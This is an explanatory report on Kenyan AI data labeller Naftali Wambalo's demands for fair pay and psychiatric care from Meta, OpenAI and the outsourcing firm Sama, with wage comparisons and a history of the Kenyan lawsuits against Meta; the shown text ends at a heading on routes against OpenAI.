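# Naftali Wambalo's demands for fair pay and accountability from AI companies

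## What did Naftali Wambalo say AI companies owe their workers in Kenya?

Naftali Wambalo is a Kenyan mathematics graduate who worked in Nairobi for Sama, an American outsourcing firm whose clients included Meta and OpenAI. He labelled images and videos to train AI systems, and reviewed violent and sexual material to train software to filter it out. On 24 November 2024, the American programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with him and two other Sama workers. He said that technology companies should stop setting pay by how poor a country is, that workers needed qualified psychiatrists and psychologists, and that the companies were responsible for knowing how the work affected people.

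Besides the interview, Wambalo's public record includes news stories that repeat it, such as Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions*, and a lawsuit against Meta and Sama in which he is one of 183 petitioners. There appears to be no other interview, statement or signed letter by him in English. Many of the demands now made on behalf of Kenyan data workers therefore come from other people, especially Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama and sued both companies in 2022.

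### The work

Software that recognises objects in pictures learns from examples that people have marked by hand, a task called data labelling. Wambalo drew boxes around things in photographs and videos and named each one, saying "this is a TV, this is a microwave", according to Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, a transcript of the broadcast. On another project he labelled faces by colour, as white, black or Asian. Other labellers tag pedestrians for self-driving cars or circle abnormalities on medical scans. Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that assesses employers in the AI supply chain, counts labelling, cleaning and checking data as "data work".

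His other assignment was to help AI recognise pornography, hate speech and excessive violence on social media. A filter needs examples of what to catch, and someone has to look at them first. Wambalo told the programme's correspondent, Lesley Stahl, that he had watched killings, suicides and the physical and sexual abuse of children, eight hours a day, 40 hours a week. He said it had left him a different person.

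This work closely resembles content moderation, which means reviewing posts on a platform and removing those that break its rules. A moderator who takes down a video because it shows a murder has in effect labelled it too, and the platform can use that decision to train a filter. According to 404 Media, a technology news outlet, many people do both jobs or switch between them.

Wambalo seems to be an example of this. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, the article that accompanied the broadcast, describes him as training AI, while the court papers describe him and his fellow petitioners as Facebook content moderators. The article does not name the client that ordered his filtering project. CBS and Citizen Digital both report his wage of $2 an hour alongside the $12.50 an hour per worker that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama, but it is not clear that he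 ever worked on the OpenAI contract.

### Who hires whom

Neither Meta nor OpenAI hired Wambalo. A client company buys the work from an outsourcing firm (in Kenya often called a "BPO", for business process outsourcing), which recruits the workers, signs their contracts, pays them and provides the office and the counsellors. Coda Story (2023) reported that Sama supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa this way until the contract ended and Majorel, a Luxembourg firm, took over the work.

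Outsourcing also affects working conditions. Outsourcing firms compete with one another, and Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) explains that they risk losing a contract if they cannot deliver high output on tight timelines. They pass that pressure on to their workers. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist whom Stahl also interviewed, said she had seen workers on contracts of a month, a week or even a few days.

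Meta and the petitioners in Wambalo's lawsuit disagree about how much Meta, as the client, controlled the moderators' work. The petitioners say that posts came directly from Meta's queue, that they judged each one by Facebook's community standards, and that software controlled by Meta timed them. One petitioner, Mahlet Yilma, said in an affidavit that she had to handle 500 to 1,000 items a day, spending no more than about 60 seconds on each. Meta says that Sama alone employed the moderators, under written contracts.

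Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, said in Axios' *Sama's wins and losses training AI in Africa* (2023) that her African teams had supported taking on the Meta and OpenAI contracts because they thought it better for Africans to moderate content for African communities. She said the work turned out to be tougher than expected. Sama has since ended the harmful-content projects.

### What he asked for

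Wambalo said a company that would pay $30 for a job in the United States should not decide that "because you're Kenya, $2 is enough for you". He added, "That idea has to end."

He named no wage that would be enough, and the $30 was an illustration. He may have been asking for American pay, but his words also fit a weaker claim, that a company may pay less in Nairobi than in California so long as Kenya's poverty is not the reason. Sama replied that its pay was fair for the region. Even if that is true, it does not answer Wambalo's complaint, because he compares the wage with what the same client would pay for the same task elsewhere, and a wage that is high for the region can still fall far below that. Sama's reply does bear on his colleague Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan's statement that she lived from paycheck to paycheck and could save nothing.

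He addressed the demand to "the big tech companies", although Sama paid him. Meta and OpenAI told *60 Minutes* that they were committed to safe working conditions, including fair wages and access to mental health counselling. CBS reports no figure from either company for a fair wage in Kenya.

All the workers called the counselling at Sama woefully inadequate. Wambalo said they wanted psychiatrists and qualified psychologists "who know exactly what we are going through" instead. Sama told CBS that "fully-licensed professionals" had provided the counselling.

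Both statements could be true, since a counsellor can be licensed without being trained to treat trauma. Kenyan court papers suggest that the disagreement is about this training. The Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) quotes an affidavit in which Berhane Gebrekidan swore that the "wellness counsellors" were neither psychiatrists nor psychologists, and that most could do little more than nod and listen for 30 to 45 minutes. The petitioners asked the court to order psychiatric and psychological care in place of wellness counselling. In its reply to CBS, Sama gave the counsellors' status but did not say what they were qualified to treat.

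Stahl then asked whether companies such as Facebook knew how the work was affecting people. Berhane Gebrekidan said they did, and later that they did not care. Wambalo instead said "it's their job to know", since "they're the ones providing the work".

Her accusation is about what people at the companies think, which an outsider would find hard to prove. Wambalo's claim is about duty, so it holds whether or not anyone at Meta had read a report from Nairobi. If a client is obliged to find out, it cannot excuse itself by saying that the outsourcing firm never told it. This obligation is the first part of what lawyers call due diligence, a company's duty to look for, prevent and remedy harm to people in its supply chain. Wambalo did not use the term, and this remark covers only the duty to look for harm.

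In a statement in Nairobi Law Monthly's *Meta and Sama face legal action in Kenya*, Meta said it required its partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support" and regularly carried out independent audits of them. This helps Meta answer the charge of indifference, but the audits also make it harder for the company to claim that it did not know about its contractors' working conditions.

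In the interview, the three also complained about the pace of work, though none of them turned it into a demand. They said Sama pushed them to finish faster than the client's project required. Since Sama hired per project, a six-month job that took three months left them without pay for the other three. Wambalo said the reward for speed was a bottle of soda and two pieces of fried chicken. Sama denies pushing them in this way. It declined to be interviewed on camera, so its side consists of the short replies that CBS reported.

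### What others asked for

In the interview, Wambalo did not call for a union or ask anything of the Kenyan or American government. Others made those demands, and Motaung's written list is the fullest.

Motaung came to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama and lost the job within months, after helping to launch a union called The Alliance. He says Sama fired him for organizing the union, while Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. In the spring of 2022, his lawyers sent Meta and Sama a letter with 12 demands. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, these included better pay, better-qualified health professionals and adequate mental health insurance. He filed suit on 10 May.

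The suit seeks 16 kinds of relief on behalf of all current and former moderators at the Nairobi site, more than 240 people. *Whistle-blower sues Facebook and agent, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, for Human Trafficking* (2022), a press release from the plaintiff's law firm, Nzili & Sumbi Advocates, lists the main ones. The suit asks the court to treat the moderators as Meta's direct employees. It seeks money for each of them for the violation of their rights and for lifetime treatment of any mental illness the work caused, and it asks that Sama repay unlawful deductions from wages. The companies would also have to leave union organisers alone and post notices saying that moderators may form a union and speak about their conditions. Unlike the audits Meta says it already runs on its contractors, an independent audit of human rights and psychological health would report to the court within 30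 days.

*Daniel Motaung launches world-first case*, an announcement by Foxglove, the London legal non-profit that supports Motaung, adds a demand missing from the press release for mental health support and a pay scale equivalent to that of Facebook's own staff. This is the closest anyone comes to putting Wambalo's point about pay in writing, and it predates his interview by two and a half years. Sama disputed the accusations of low pay and poor conditions. According to The Citizen's *Whistle-blower sues Facebook's owner Meta over 'poor' working conditions*, a Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company works only with contractors that ensure above-average pay and well-being support.

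Wambalo himself belongs to a separate lawsuit, which moderators filed in March 2023, when Sama was about to lay off 260 of them. The Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) lists him as the 77th petitioner, one of those the court allowed to join on 13 April. Berhane Gebrekidan and Nathan Nkunzimana, the third worker in the interview, are also petitioners.

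The petitioners ask for pay of KSh 400,000 a month before tax, backdated to the day each of them started. That is about $3,100 at the exchange rate Citizen Digital used, or nearly $18 an hour for a 40-hour week. It is more than the hourly rate OpenAI agreed to pay Sama for each worker, which included overheads and profit. The petitioners also want lifelong treatment at the companies' expense and damages for each moderator that total KSh 50 million across the three largest categories. They ask for a mental health support system in Nairobi identical to the one at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park and Dublin, and for notices on the wall affirming the right to form a union.

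The petition Wambalo joined demands union rights, which he did not call for on television. How much weight to give this is a matter of judgement. He presumably doesn't object to what the petition seeks, but lawyers drafted it for a large group, so it doesn't show which parts he cares about most. OpenAI is not a respondent, so the lawsuit cannot secure whatever he thinks OpenAI owes its workers.

Other demands are linked to Wambalo only by a shared cause. Wako-Ojiwa told *60 Minutes* that labour law should recognise digital work in Kenya and other countries, because companies that meet resistance in one place shut down and move to a neighbouring country. In 2023, four people who had trained ChatGPT at Sama petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate the welfare of young Kenyans working for technology firms through third parties. Mwananchi's *How cases against technology giants could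 shape digital jobs in Kenya* names all four, and Wambalo is not one of them. Joan Kinyua described unpaid tasks on Remotasks, a website where workers signed up directly and were paid by the task, in the same *60 Minutes* broadcast. Its operator, Scale AI, said it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. According to the AI Now Institute, Kinyua is now founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for the recognition and fair treatment of data workers.

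| Demand | Who made it, and where | In Wambalo's recorded words? | In the petition he joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay not set low because Kenya is poor | Wambalo, *60 Minutes* | Yes | As a figure: KSh 400,000 a month |
| Qualified psychiatrists and psychologists | Wambalo, *60 Minutes* | Yes | Yes |
| Client companies must know the work's effects | Wambalo, *60 Minutes* | Yes | Not in those terms |
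| Health care and pay scale of Meta's own staff | Motaung's 2022 suit | No | Mental health support only |
| Compensation and lifelong treatment | Motaung's 2022 suit | No | Yes |
| Freedom to form a union | Motaung's 2022 suit | No | Yes |
| Independent human rights audit | Motaung's 2022 suit | No | No |
| Labour law that covers digital work | Wako-Ojiwa, *60 Minutes* | No | No |
| Parliamentary investigation | Four former ChatGPT trainers, National Assembly, 2023 | No | No |

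## What would fair pay and adequate mental health care require?

There are at least four standards for judging Wambalo's $2 an hour: the legal minimum, a local living wage, a share of what the client pays, and equal pay across countries. They lead to very different conclusions.

The exact wage is slightly uncertain. CBS News reported $1.50 to $2 an hour, which Wambalo said was before tax. In *TIME* magazine's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour on Sama's project for OpenAI, after seeing payslips and internal documents. Sama told him that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. If the gross wage is $2 an hour, working 40 hours a week pays about $347 a month, or KSh 44,700 at 129 shillings to the dollar.

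### The legal minimum and the living wage

Kenya's government sets minimum wages by occupation and place. WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage*, a table from a Dutch foundation that collects pay data, lists the rate for general workers, cleaners and messengers in Nairobi as KSh 16,113.75 a month from November 2024. WageIndicator says new rates took effect on 1 May 2026. A full-time worker paid $2 an hour earns nearly three times the 2024 rate.

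Other occupations have higher minimum wages. When Sama was working for OpenAI, the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, while Perrigo calculated that the most junior labellers could expect to take home at least $1.32. Tax may explain some of the gap, because his figure is after tax and the legal minimum presumably is not.

A living wage is harder to estimate than a legal minimum because it has to cover a decent standard of living for a family. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* (2025) puts it at KSh 40,655 ($315) a month. The estimate assumes a family of five with one adult working full-time and another working about two-thirds of the time (1.69 workers). The family needs KSh 56,762 a month, so each full-time worker has to bring home about KSh 33,600. The rest of the living wage presumably covers tax and other deductions.

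On a 40-hour week, this living wage works out at about $1.82 an hour. Pay of $2 an hour is slightly above that, while $1.50 is 18% below it. Naivasha is a smaller town north-west of Nairobi, so a figure for the capital would probably be higher. Someone supporting the same family alone would need to take home the full KSh 56,762, which is more than $2 an hour provides even before tax. However, the estimate is for 2025 and the moderators in Wambalo's lawsuit had left by 2023, so inflation makes Sama's pay look worse in this comparison than it was.

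According to Fairwork, Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary in August 2025 from KSh 30,120 to KSh 30,805 a month, about three-quarters of the Naivasha estimate. Sama says it uses the Anker method, the standard way of calculating a living wage, but Fairwork found that the company had left workers' dependants out of the food costs. Food is usually a poor household's largest expense, so leaving them out considerably lowers the calculated living wage.

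Hourly comparisons also assume steady work. If a six-month job ended after three months, as Wambalo and his colleagues described, a worker paid $347 a month would average about $173 a month over the full six, well below any estimate of a living wage.

### What the client pays

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so a labeller on $2 received 16% of the rate. A Sama spokesperson told Perrigo that the rate covered "all costs", including infrastructure and the pay and benefits of labellers, quality analysts and team leaders. Each billed hour therefore paid for some of the time of at least two other people, so wages as a whole took more than 16% and the remaining 84% was not all profit. Sama would also have had to recruit and train people. It gave no breakdown, so its profit is unknown.

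Without that breakdown it is hard to say what percentage would be fair. The billing rate is more useful for working out what a pay rise would cost the client. Suppose Sama had doubled the wage to $4 and passed on the whole increase. The rate would have gone from $12.50 to $14.50, a rise of 16%. OpenAI's three contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at the original rate, so the extra cost would have been around $32,000. (It would have been somewhat more in practice, because some payroll costs rise with wages.)

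OpenAI could surely have afforded this, since it was in talks with investors at a reported valuation of $29 billion when Perrigo's article appeared in January 2023. Sama may not have been able to raise wages by itself, because an outsourcing firm that charges 16% more than its rivals may lose the contract. This is a reason to put the demand to the client, as Wambalo did.

### Equal pay across countries

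Wambalo's hypothetical American wage of $30 is fifteen times the Kenyan wage of $2. Equal pay in dollars would be an extremely demanding standard and leave Kenyan workers better off than Americans in the same job, because a dollar buys more in Nairobi. The KSh 400,000 a month that he and his fellow petitioners seek lies between the two wages. It is almost ten times the Naivasha living wage, and paying it would more than double the bill for a client charged OpenAI's rate.

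Leila Janah, who founded Sama as Samasource, argued against paying far above local rates. In 2018 the company paid about $9 a day to people who had typically earned $2 or less, according to the BBC's *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars*. Janah said it was critical not to pay wages that would "distort local labour markets". She thought paying substantially more could raise housing and food prices in the communities where workers lived.

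The argument that higher pay would raise local prices seems weak at the scale of one company. Samasource had a little over 1,000 people in its Nairobi office, in a city of over four million. About three-quarters of them came from slums, so a large raise might have affected rents in a few neighbourhoods, but it seems unlikely to have raised prices across the city. A better objection to very high pay is that clients would send the work elsewhere. Neither objection does much to justify paying less than a family needs to live on.

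The table sets two levels of pay against the four standards.

| Standard | Amount | $2 an hour | Sama's lowest Kenyan salary from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum, general workers in Nairobi, November 2024 | KSh 16,114 a month | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Living wage, Lake Naivasha, 2025 | KSh 40,655 a month | 110% | 76% |
| OpenAI's billing rate, 2021 | $12.50 an hour | 16% | No comparable rate |
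| Wambalo's American comparison | $30 an hour | One fifteenth | About one twenty-second, on a 40-hour week |

### Was the pay fair for the region?

Sama's defence is that it paid a fair wage for the region. There is unusually good evidence for this if it means that Sama's jobs were better than the others available. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) ran a randomised trial in partnership with the company, dividing 1,115 applicants for its free ten-day digital skills course into three groups. The training alone went to 286 people, while 548 received the training and a referral for a job at Sama, though they still had to pass its interview. The other 281 received neither.

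About two and a half years later, people in the referral group were earning 37% more than those who had received nothing, a gain of KSh 4,973 a month on an average of KSh 13,440. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower, and they had more savings and reported greater satisfaction with their lives. The job seems to have produced the gain in earnings, since training alone made no statistically significant difference to them by then. Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the effect of having a job there was roughly twice as large.

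Longer hours account for part of the increase in earnings. The referral group worked 22% more hours a week than the group that received nothing, so its earnings per hour were only about 12% higher. Atkin and colleagues put average pay at Sama, including benefits, at $301 a month, about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage, and called it generous.

The trial is good evidence that a Sama job was better than the alternatives for young people in Nairobi, around 60% of whom were unemployed when they applied. The pay may still have been unfair, because a job can be much better than unemployment and still pay too little to support a family. The trial also provides little evidence about whether the work was safe. The jobs that Atkin and colleagues describe involved tagging images and classifying data, and their surveys measured life satisfaction but did not test for trauma.

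The trial also did not cover what happens when the work disappears. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, points out that Sama was hiring during the study because of a large client contract. In April 2026, the company issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. People who left Sama during the trial still earned more than the comparison group, but they had left one at a time. Finding a good job is presumably harder when a thousand others with the same skills are also looking.

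WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives some idea of pay across the wider industry. Around the time of those layoffs, the foundation and Kenya's Data Labelers Association collected 57 anonymous survey responses from data workers. Data work has no minimum wage of its own, but 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of KSh 21,850 from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and men earned KSh 26,107. These averages are not adjusted for hours worked.

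Far fewer reached what WageIndicator calls the Living Tariff, the pay a self-employed worker needs for living expenses plus costs such as internet access, electricity and insurance. Two in ten men earned that much, some by working extremely long hours, and none of the women did.

These percentages are rough because the survey had only 57 respondents, so two in ten men is probably about half a dozen people. The respondents were volunteers, and an association that campaigns for better conditions helped distribute the survey, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The Living Tariff is also a demanding test for workers whose employers provide the desk, computer and electricity. Still, Fairwork also found pay above the legal minimum but below a living wage at Sama.

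### What the psychiatric assessments found

Better pay would not have made the material less disturbing. Sama paid junior labellers on the OpenAI project a bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit text, on top of a $170 basic salary. When Sama cancelled the project in 2022, most of them moved to other work and lost the bonus. One told Perrigo that they had objected because the project was "a way to provide for our families". All four employees he interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred.

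The largest body of medical evidence comes from the lawsuit that Wambalo joined. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 moderators, and the petitioners' lawyers filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024. He classed 81% as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) describes one moderator who woke in cold sweats and another who came to fear dotted patterns after seeing maggots in a decomposing hand.

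In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, Kanyanya said that many former moderators remained "in a precarious emotional state" about a year after leaving the work. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the lawsuit. Martha Dark of Foxglove, which supports the case, said the work had traumatised "100 percent" of the former moderators tested.

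Dark's figure is not a reliable estimate for moderators in general, because everyone assessed was suing Meta and Sama and had volunteered for the assessment. People with symptoms are more likely to join a lawsuit about their health and volunteer for an assessment, and a diagnosis would help their claim.

Volunteering alone can't explain the result, though. By Stockwell's count, the 144 came from 185 people in the claim. Even if none of the other 41 had PTSD, about 63% of the whole group would have had severe PTSD. Unless the diagnoses are badly wrong, that is far above the World Health Organization's estimate that around 4% of people have PTSD at any point in their lives.

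It is harder to show how much of the illness the work caused. Kanyanya examined the moderators after they had lost their jobs, and some may have had earlier traumas. A useful comparison group would be Sama employees who labelled ordinary images, since they had the same employer, lived in the same city and earned similar pay. If they had much lower rates of PTSD, it would be difficult to attribute the difference to anything but the material. Without such a group, the assessments support individual claims of illness better than any estimate of the risk of moderation.

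The WageIndicator survey is more recent, but its evidence is weaker and concerns data work in general. Six in ten respondents said their work was mentally exhausting, which could reflect long hours and fear of redundancy as much as the content they saw.

### What adequate care would include

Mental health care should begin before the job starts. Fairwork's standards require employers to warn applicants that they may see violent content, and to have policies against the stress that repeated exposure can cause. Berhane Gebrekidan told CBS News that she thought she was taking a translation job. Clinical assessments at the start of the job and at intervals afterward would help catch illness early and distinguish it from conditions a worker already had. The results would have to stay confidential, or managers could use them to get rid of workers who showed symptoms.

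Workers also need limits on what they see. Three employees told Perrigo that they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70, about one every eight minutes. OpenAI said it had understood there would be a limit on exposure to explicit content and that workers could refuse any task without penalty, though it gave no figure for the limit. Meta told Stockwell that moderators could blur graphic content or view it in black and white. This may make each image easier to bear without reducing the number they have to view.

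Adequate care requires counselling that workers can get to. The four OpenAI labellers said sessions were rare because of the pressure to be productive, and one said that Sama's managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. An independent clinician with the authority to take someone off harmful material would at least take that decision away from the managers responsible for output. Sessions should also be in paid time. Sama workers told Fairwork during its 2025 assessment that sessions could fall outside paid time, and the company then changed its overtime policy to count them.

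Finally, treatment has to continue after the contract ends. Kanyanya's findings suggest that some moderators will need it for a year or more, and a worker who has just lost a $2-an-hour job probably can't afford it. The Kenyan court's 2023 interim order on medical care could provide only temporary help, because an interim order lasts until the judges decide the case.

Meta has already agreed to some of these measures in the United States. In 2020 the company, then called Facebook, agreed without admitting wrongdoing to pay $52 million to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, a lawsuit by American moderators who worked for its contractors. The settlement covered about 11,250 people in four states. Each was due at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis and up to $50,000 for the most serious injuries. Contractors had to screen applicants for emotional resilience and offer moderators who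 regularly saw graphic content weekly individual sessions with a licensed mental health professional.

The settlement did not cover anyone in Kenya. Its average payment, about $4,600 before legal fees, would equal roughly 13 months' wages at $2 an hour. The Kenyan petitioners seek main damages of about $388,000 per moderator, nearly eight times the American maximum, although theirs is an opening claim and the American figure was a compromise. The American moderators also did not get the lifelong treatment that the Kenyans are asking for.

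## Can Meta or OpenAI be held responsible for workers hired by a contractor?

Meta might be held responsible, but no court appears to have decided. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed two cases against Meta to go ahead, Daniel Motaung's and the one Wambalo joined. On the same day, it threw out an earlier finding that Meta was the moderators' main employer. By December 2026, there was no sign of a judgment on liability or an award of damages in either case. OpenAI is not a party to either case.

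Wambalo's case is *Arendse & 182 others*, which also fits CBS News' description of about 200 people suing Sama and Meta.

### Does Meta do business in Kenya?

Meta's first defence is that Kenyan courts have no power over it. It told the court that it was not "resident, domiciled, nor trading in Kenya", according to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023). The two Meta companies in the case have their offices in California and Dublin. They also argued that Kenya's constitution, on which the moderators base their claims, did not bind foreign corporations.

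The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook has millions of users in Kenya, earns revenue from them and pays the country's digital service tax. She cited an Australian decision that Valve, an American company, carried on business in Australia because it had many online customers there and earned significant revenue from them. If she is right about the tax, Meta can hardly maintain that it does no trade in Kenya. Meta's lawyer answered that a foreign company can trade there only after complying with the Companies Act, but Meta gave no sworn evidence for either of its applications to dismiss the cases.

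In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. Motaung had not obtained the court's permission to deliver his papers to Meta abroad, and Gakeri gave him a chance to correct this instead of dismissing the claim. The decision was narrower than a ruling that Meta could be sued in Kenya, which is how the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes it. In January 2024, Gakeri granted the permission Motaung needed, according to Nothias, a New York University researcher who published an overview of the Kenyan cases against Meta in 2026.

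The group case avoided this problem because Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi gave permission at the start. On 20 April 2023 he rejected Meta's objections. The moderators alleged violations that took place inside Kenya, so he did not think the case applied Kenyan law abroad. He also thought it did not matter whether the workspace was physical or virtual.

Both were jurisdiction rulings. They kept Meta in the cases without deciding whether it had done anything wrong.

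### Who employed the moderators?

Meta's second defence is that Sama alone employed the moderators. They had written contracts with Sama, and Sama accepts that it was their employer. Meta's lawyers say Meta recruited nobody and issued no redundancy notices, and that a court should not hold it to a contract it never signed.

The moderators argue that Meta was their employer in practice. They say its software sent them posts, timed their decisions and tracked their movements, and that their measured performance appeared on their payslips and affected their pay. Mahlet Yilma, one of the petitioners, swore that Meta also controlled the training materials, the number of moderators and the psychological support.

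Her affidavit also contains evidence that helps Meta. She said that Sama controlled days off and leave, and that she had to ask Sama to take her off night shifts because of her insomnia. In 2019 her team leader moved her to days for one week and then put her back on nights. She said Sama made no substantial change after a psychiatrist recommended day shifts in 2021. A court could take this as a sign that Sama was a real employer with its own authority over staff.

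Hiring workers through a contractor would not necessarily clear Meta of responsibility, since two companies can share an employer's duties. Many clients set quality standards for their contractors, but if Meta also set the pace of work and each worker's pay, it was doing much of what an employer does.

The moderators may not need to prove that Meta employed them. In his April 2023 ruling for the Employment and Labour Relations Court, Nderi held that someone with "control and authority over another" can violate the other person's rights even without a contract between them. He said the court would consider at trial whether Meta was liable as an employer, as a supervisor in control of the moderators, or both.

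Whether Meta employed the workers or only controlled their work could affect which of Wambalo's demands succeed. A claim for higher wages or unfair dismissal seems to require an employer, so the demand for KSh 400,000 a month probably depends on proving that Meta employed them. A claim for psychological injury might succeed on control alone, and it is closer to Wambalo's own argument about the companies' duty to know.

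### The 2023 order for psychiatric care

A third judge, Byram Ongaya, went much further on 2 June 2023. He found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was its agent. In his view, Meta owned the work, provided the digital workspace, supervised the moderators through software and used its measurements to calculate their pay. Sama recruited and trained them, supplied the office and acted as a human resources manager.

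Ongaya complained that the companies had provided little evidence about the terms between them. He had also struck out sworn statements from Meta and from Majorel, the firm that replaced Sama, because the signatories had not sworn them properly. He therefore made his finding without Meta's full account of the facts.

His ruling came with an interim order requiring Meta and Sama to stop the redundancies, extend contracts that were about to expire and replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care. They also had to sort out the immigration status of foreign moderators, some of whom were refugees whose permission to stay depended on the job.

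Foxglove (2023) told its supporters that Facebook was now "legally responsible for these workers". This was an overstatement, because the court had not yet held a trial. It is also unclear whether any moderator received the psychiatric care.

The order may have harmed other moderators too. It barred Meta from hiring replacements through Majorel unless Meta kept the existing moderators in work. Majorel's lawyer later told the Court of Appeal that the order had prevented Majorel from moderating content and forced it to make more than 200 of its own staff redundant in December 2023. TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* instead attributes the layoffs to Majorel's failure to secure Meta's business.

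### Mediation and the contempt request

In August 2023 the two sides agreed to settlement talks. Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, and a labour ministry official were to mediate for 21 days from 23 August, but the talks collapsed in October. Mutemi said that Meta and Sama kept asking for more time and then refused to accept responsibility. DW reports that the moderators turned down an offer as too low, which suggests the companies were willing to pay something.

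Sama said it was disappointed. According to eNCA's *Sacked Kenya moderators say mediation with Meta collapses*, Sama said it had reached a "mutually agreed resolution" with about 60 moderators outside the mediation. These appear to be the only settlements either company has announced in the Kenyan cases. Sama did not disclose their terms or say whether the 60 included any of the petitioners.

The remaining moderators asked the court to find Meta in contempt because laid-off workers had not received the pay the interim order required. Sama said everyone with a valid contract had received or was receiving their pay. On 7 December 2023 Nderi refused the request, finding no deliberate contempt. He gave Mutemi 45 days to amend it and said the case would have priority if the two sides did not settle, according to The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

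Foxglove's Martha Dark told Reuters that the June ruling was still the most important one because Meta could "no longer hide behind outsourcers", but the ruling ended nine months later.

### Two appeal judgments on one day

On 20 September 2024 the same three appeal judges issued two judgments, one against Meta and one largely in its favour.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's attempts to get out of both cases. The court said that whether Meta does business in Kenya, whether the alleged violations happened there and whether it employed Motaung were questions of fact that a court could answer only after a full hearing. Meta lost its appeals but can still raise both defences at trial. TechCabal reported that the decision "means Meta can be held liable", which is true only in the sense that liability remains possible.

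In the other judgment, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), the Court of Appeal of Kenya set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety". The judges said he had in effect written a final judgment before anyone had tested the evidence. Their decision removed the finding that Meta was the principal employer, along with the orders on contracts, immigration and psychiatric care.

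The appeal judges said the moderators' alleged illnesses and their causes were key issues for the trial. They noted the companies' complaint that the moderators had produced only one medical report, which diagnosed insomnia. The moderators' lawyers filed psychiatric assessments less than three months later. These should largely answer that complaint at trial, but they came too late to stop the judges from overturning the order for psychiatric care.

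Muthoni's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (2024), published in the Kenyan newspaper *The Standard*, covers both judgments. Other accounts leave one out. Nothias, for example, calls the appeal a significant blow to Meta and repeats the finding that Meta was the "true employer", but doesn't mention that the same court had overturned that finding, which now has no legal force.

### Where the cases stand

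After the appeal, Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026. Capital News (2026) reported that the court postponed the rulings without setting a new date, and that the petitioners were considering asking Kenya's chief justice to intervene. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the postponement delayed "progress towards trial", so the rulings were probably procedural, not final. There seems to have been no ruling in either case since. More than four and a half years after Motaung filed his claim, the court still has not heard all the evidence.

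Both sides can be blamed for some of the delay. Meta has challenged jurisdiction at each stage, which Nothias describes as largely an attempt to stall. But Motaung had to go back for permission to serve Meta abroad, and the moderators spent more than a year defending an interim ruling that the appeal judges thought plainly excessive.

News reports often exaggerate the amount at stake. The moderators' petition does not contain the $1.6 billion figure that TechCabal reports. The fixed damages it seeks come to at most KSh 51 million each, including KSh 1 million for anyone Majorel refused to hire. For 183 people, that is about KSh 9.3 billion, or $72 million.

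They also want back pay and a year's salary for unfair dismissal. TechCabal puts their actual pay at about KSh 60,000 a month. Raising that to KSh 400,000 for four years, the longest anyone could have moderated Facebook posts at Sama, would bring the total to roughly $100 million, not counting interest or the cost of lifelong treatment.

The larger figure seems to come from a separate case in Kenya's High Court. Two Ethiopian researchers and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, accuse Facebook of amplifying hatred during Ethiopia's civil war and want a restitution fund of 1.6 billion for victims. Nothias links the fund to the right lawsuit but mistakenly gives that lawsuit the name of the moderators' case, *Arendse*.

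Another group of moderators went to court in August 2026. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty people are claiming KSh 3.6 billion over trauma and exploitation. One of them, under the code name MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not obey. The claim averages KSh 120 million (about $930,000) per person, more than twice the fixed damages in Wambalo's case. These are opening demands, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

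### Is there a route against OpenAI?

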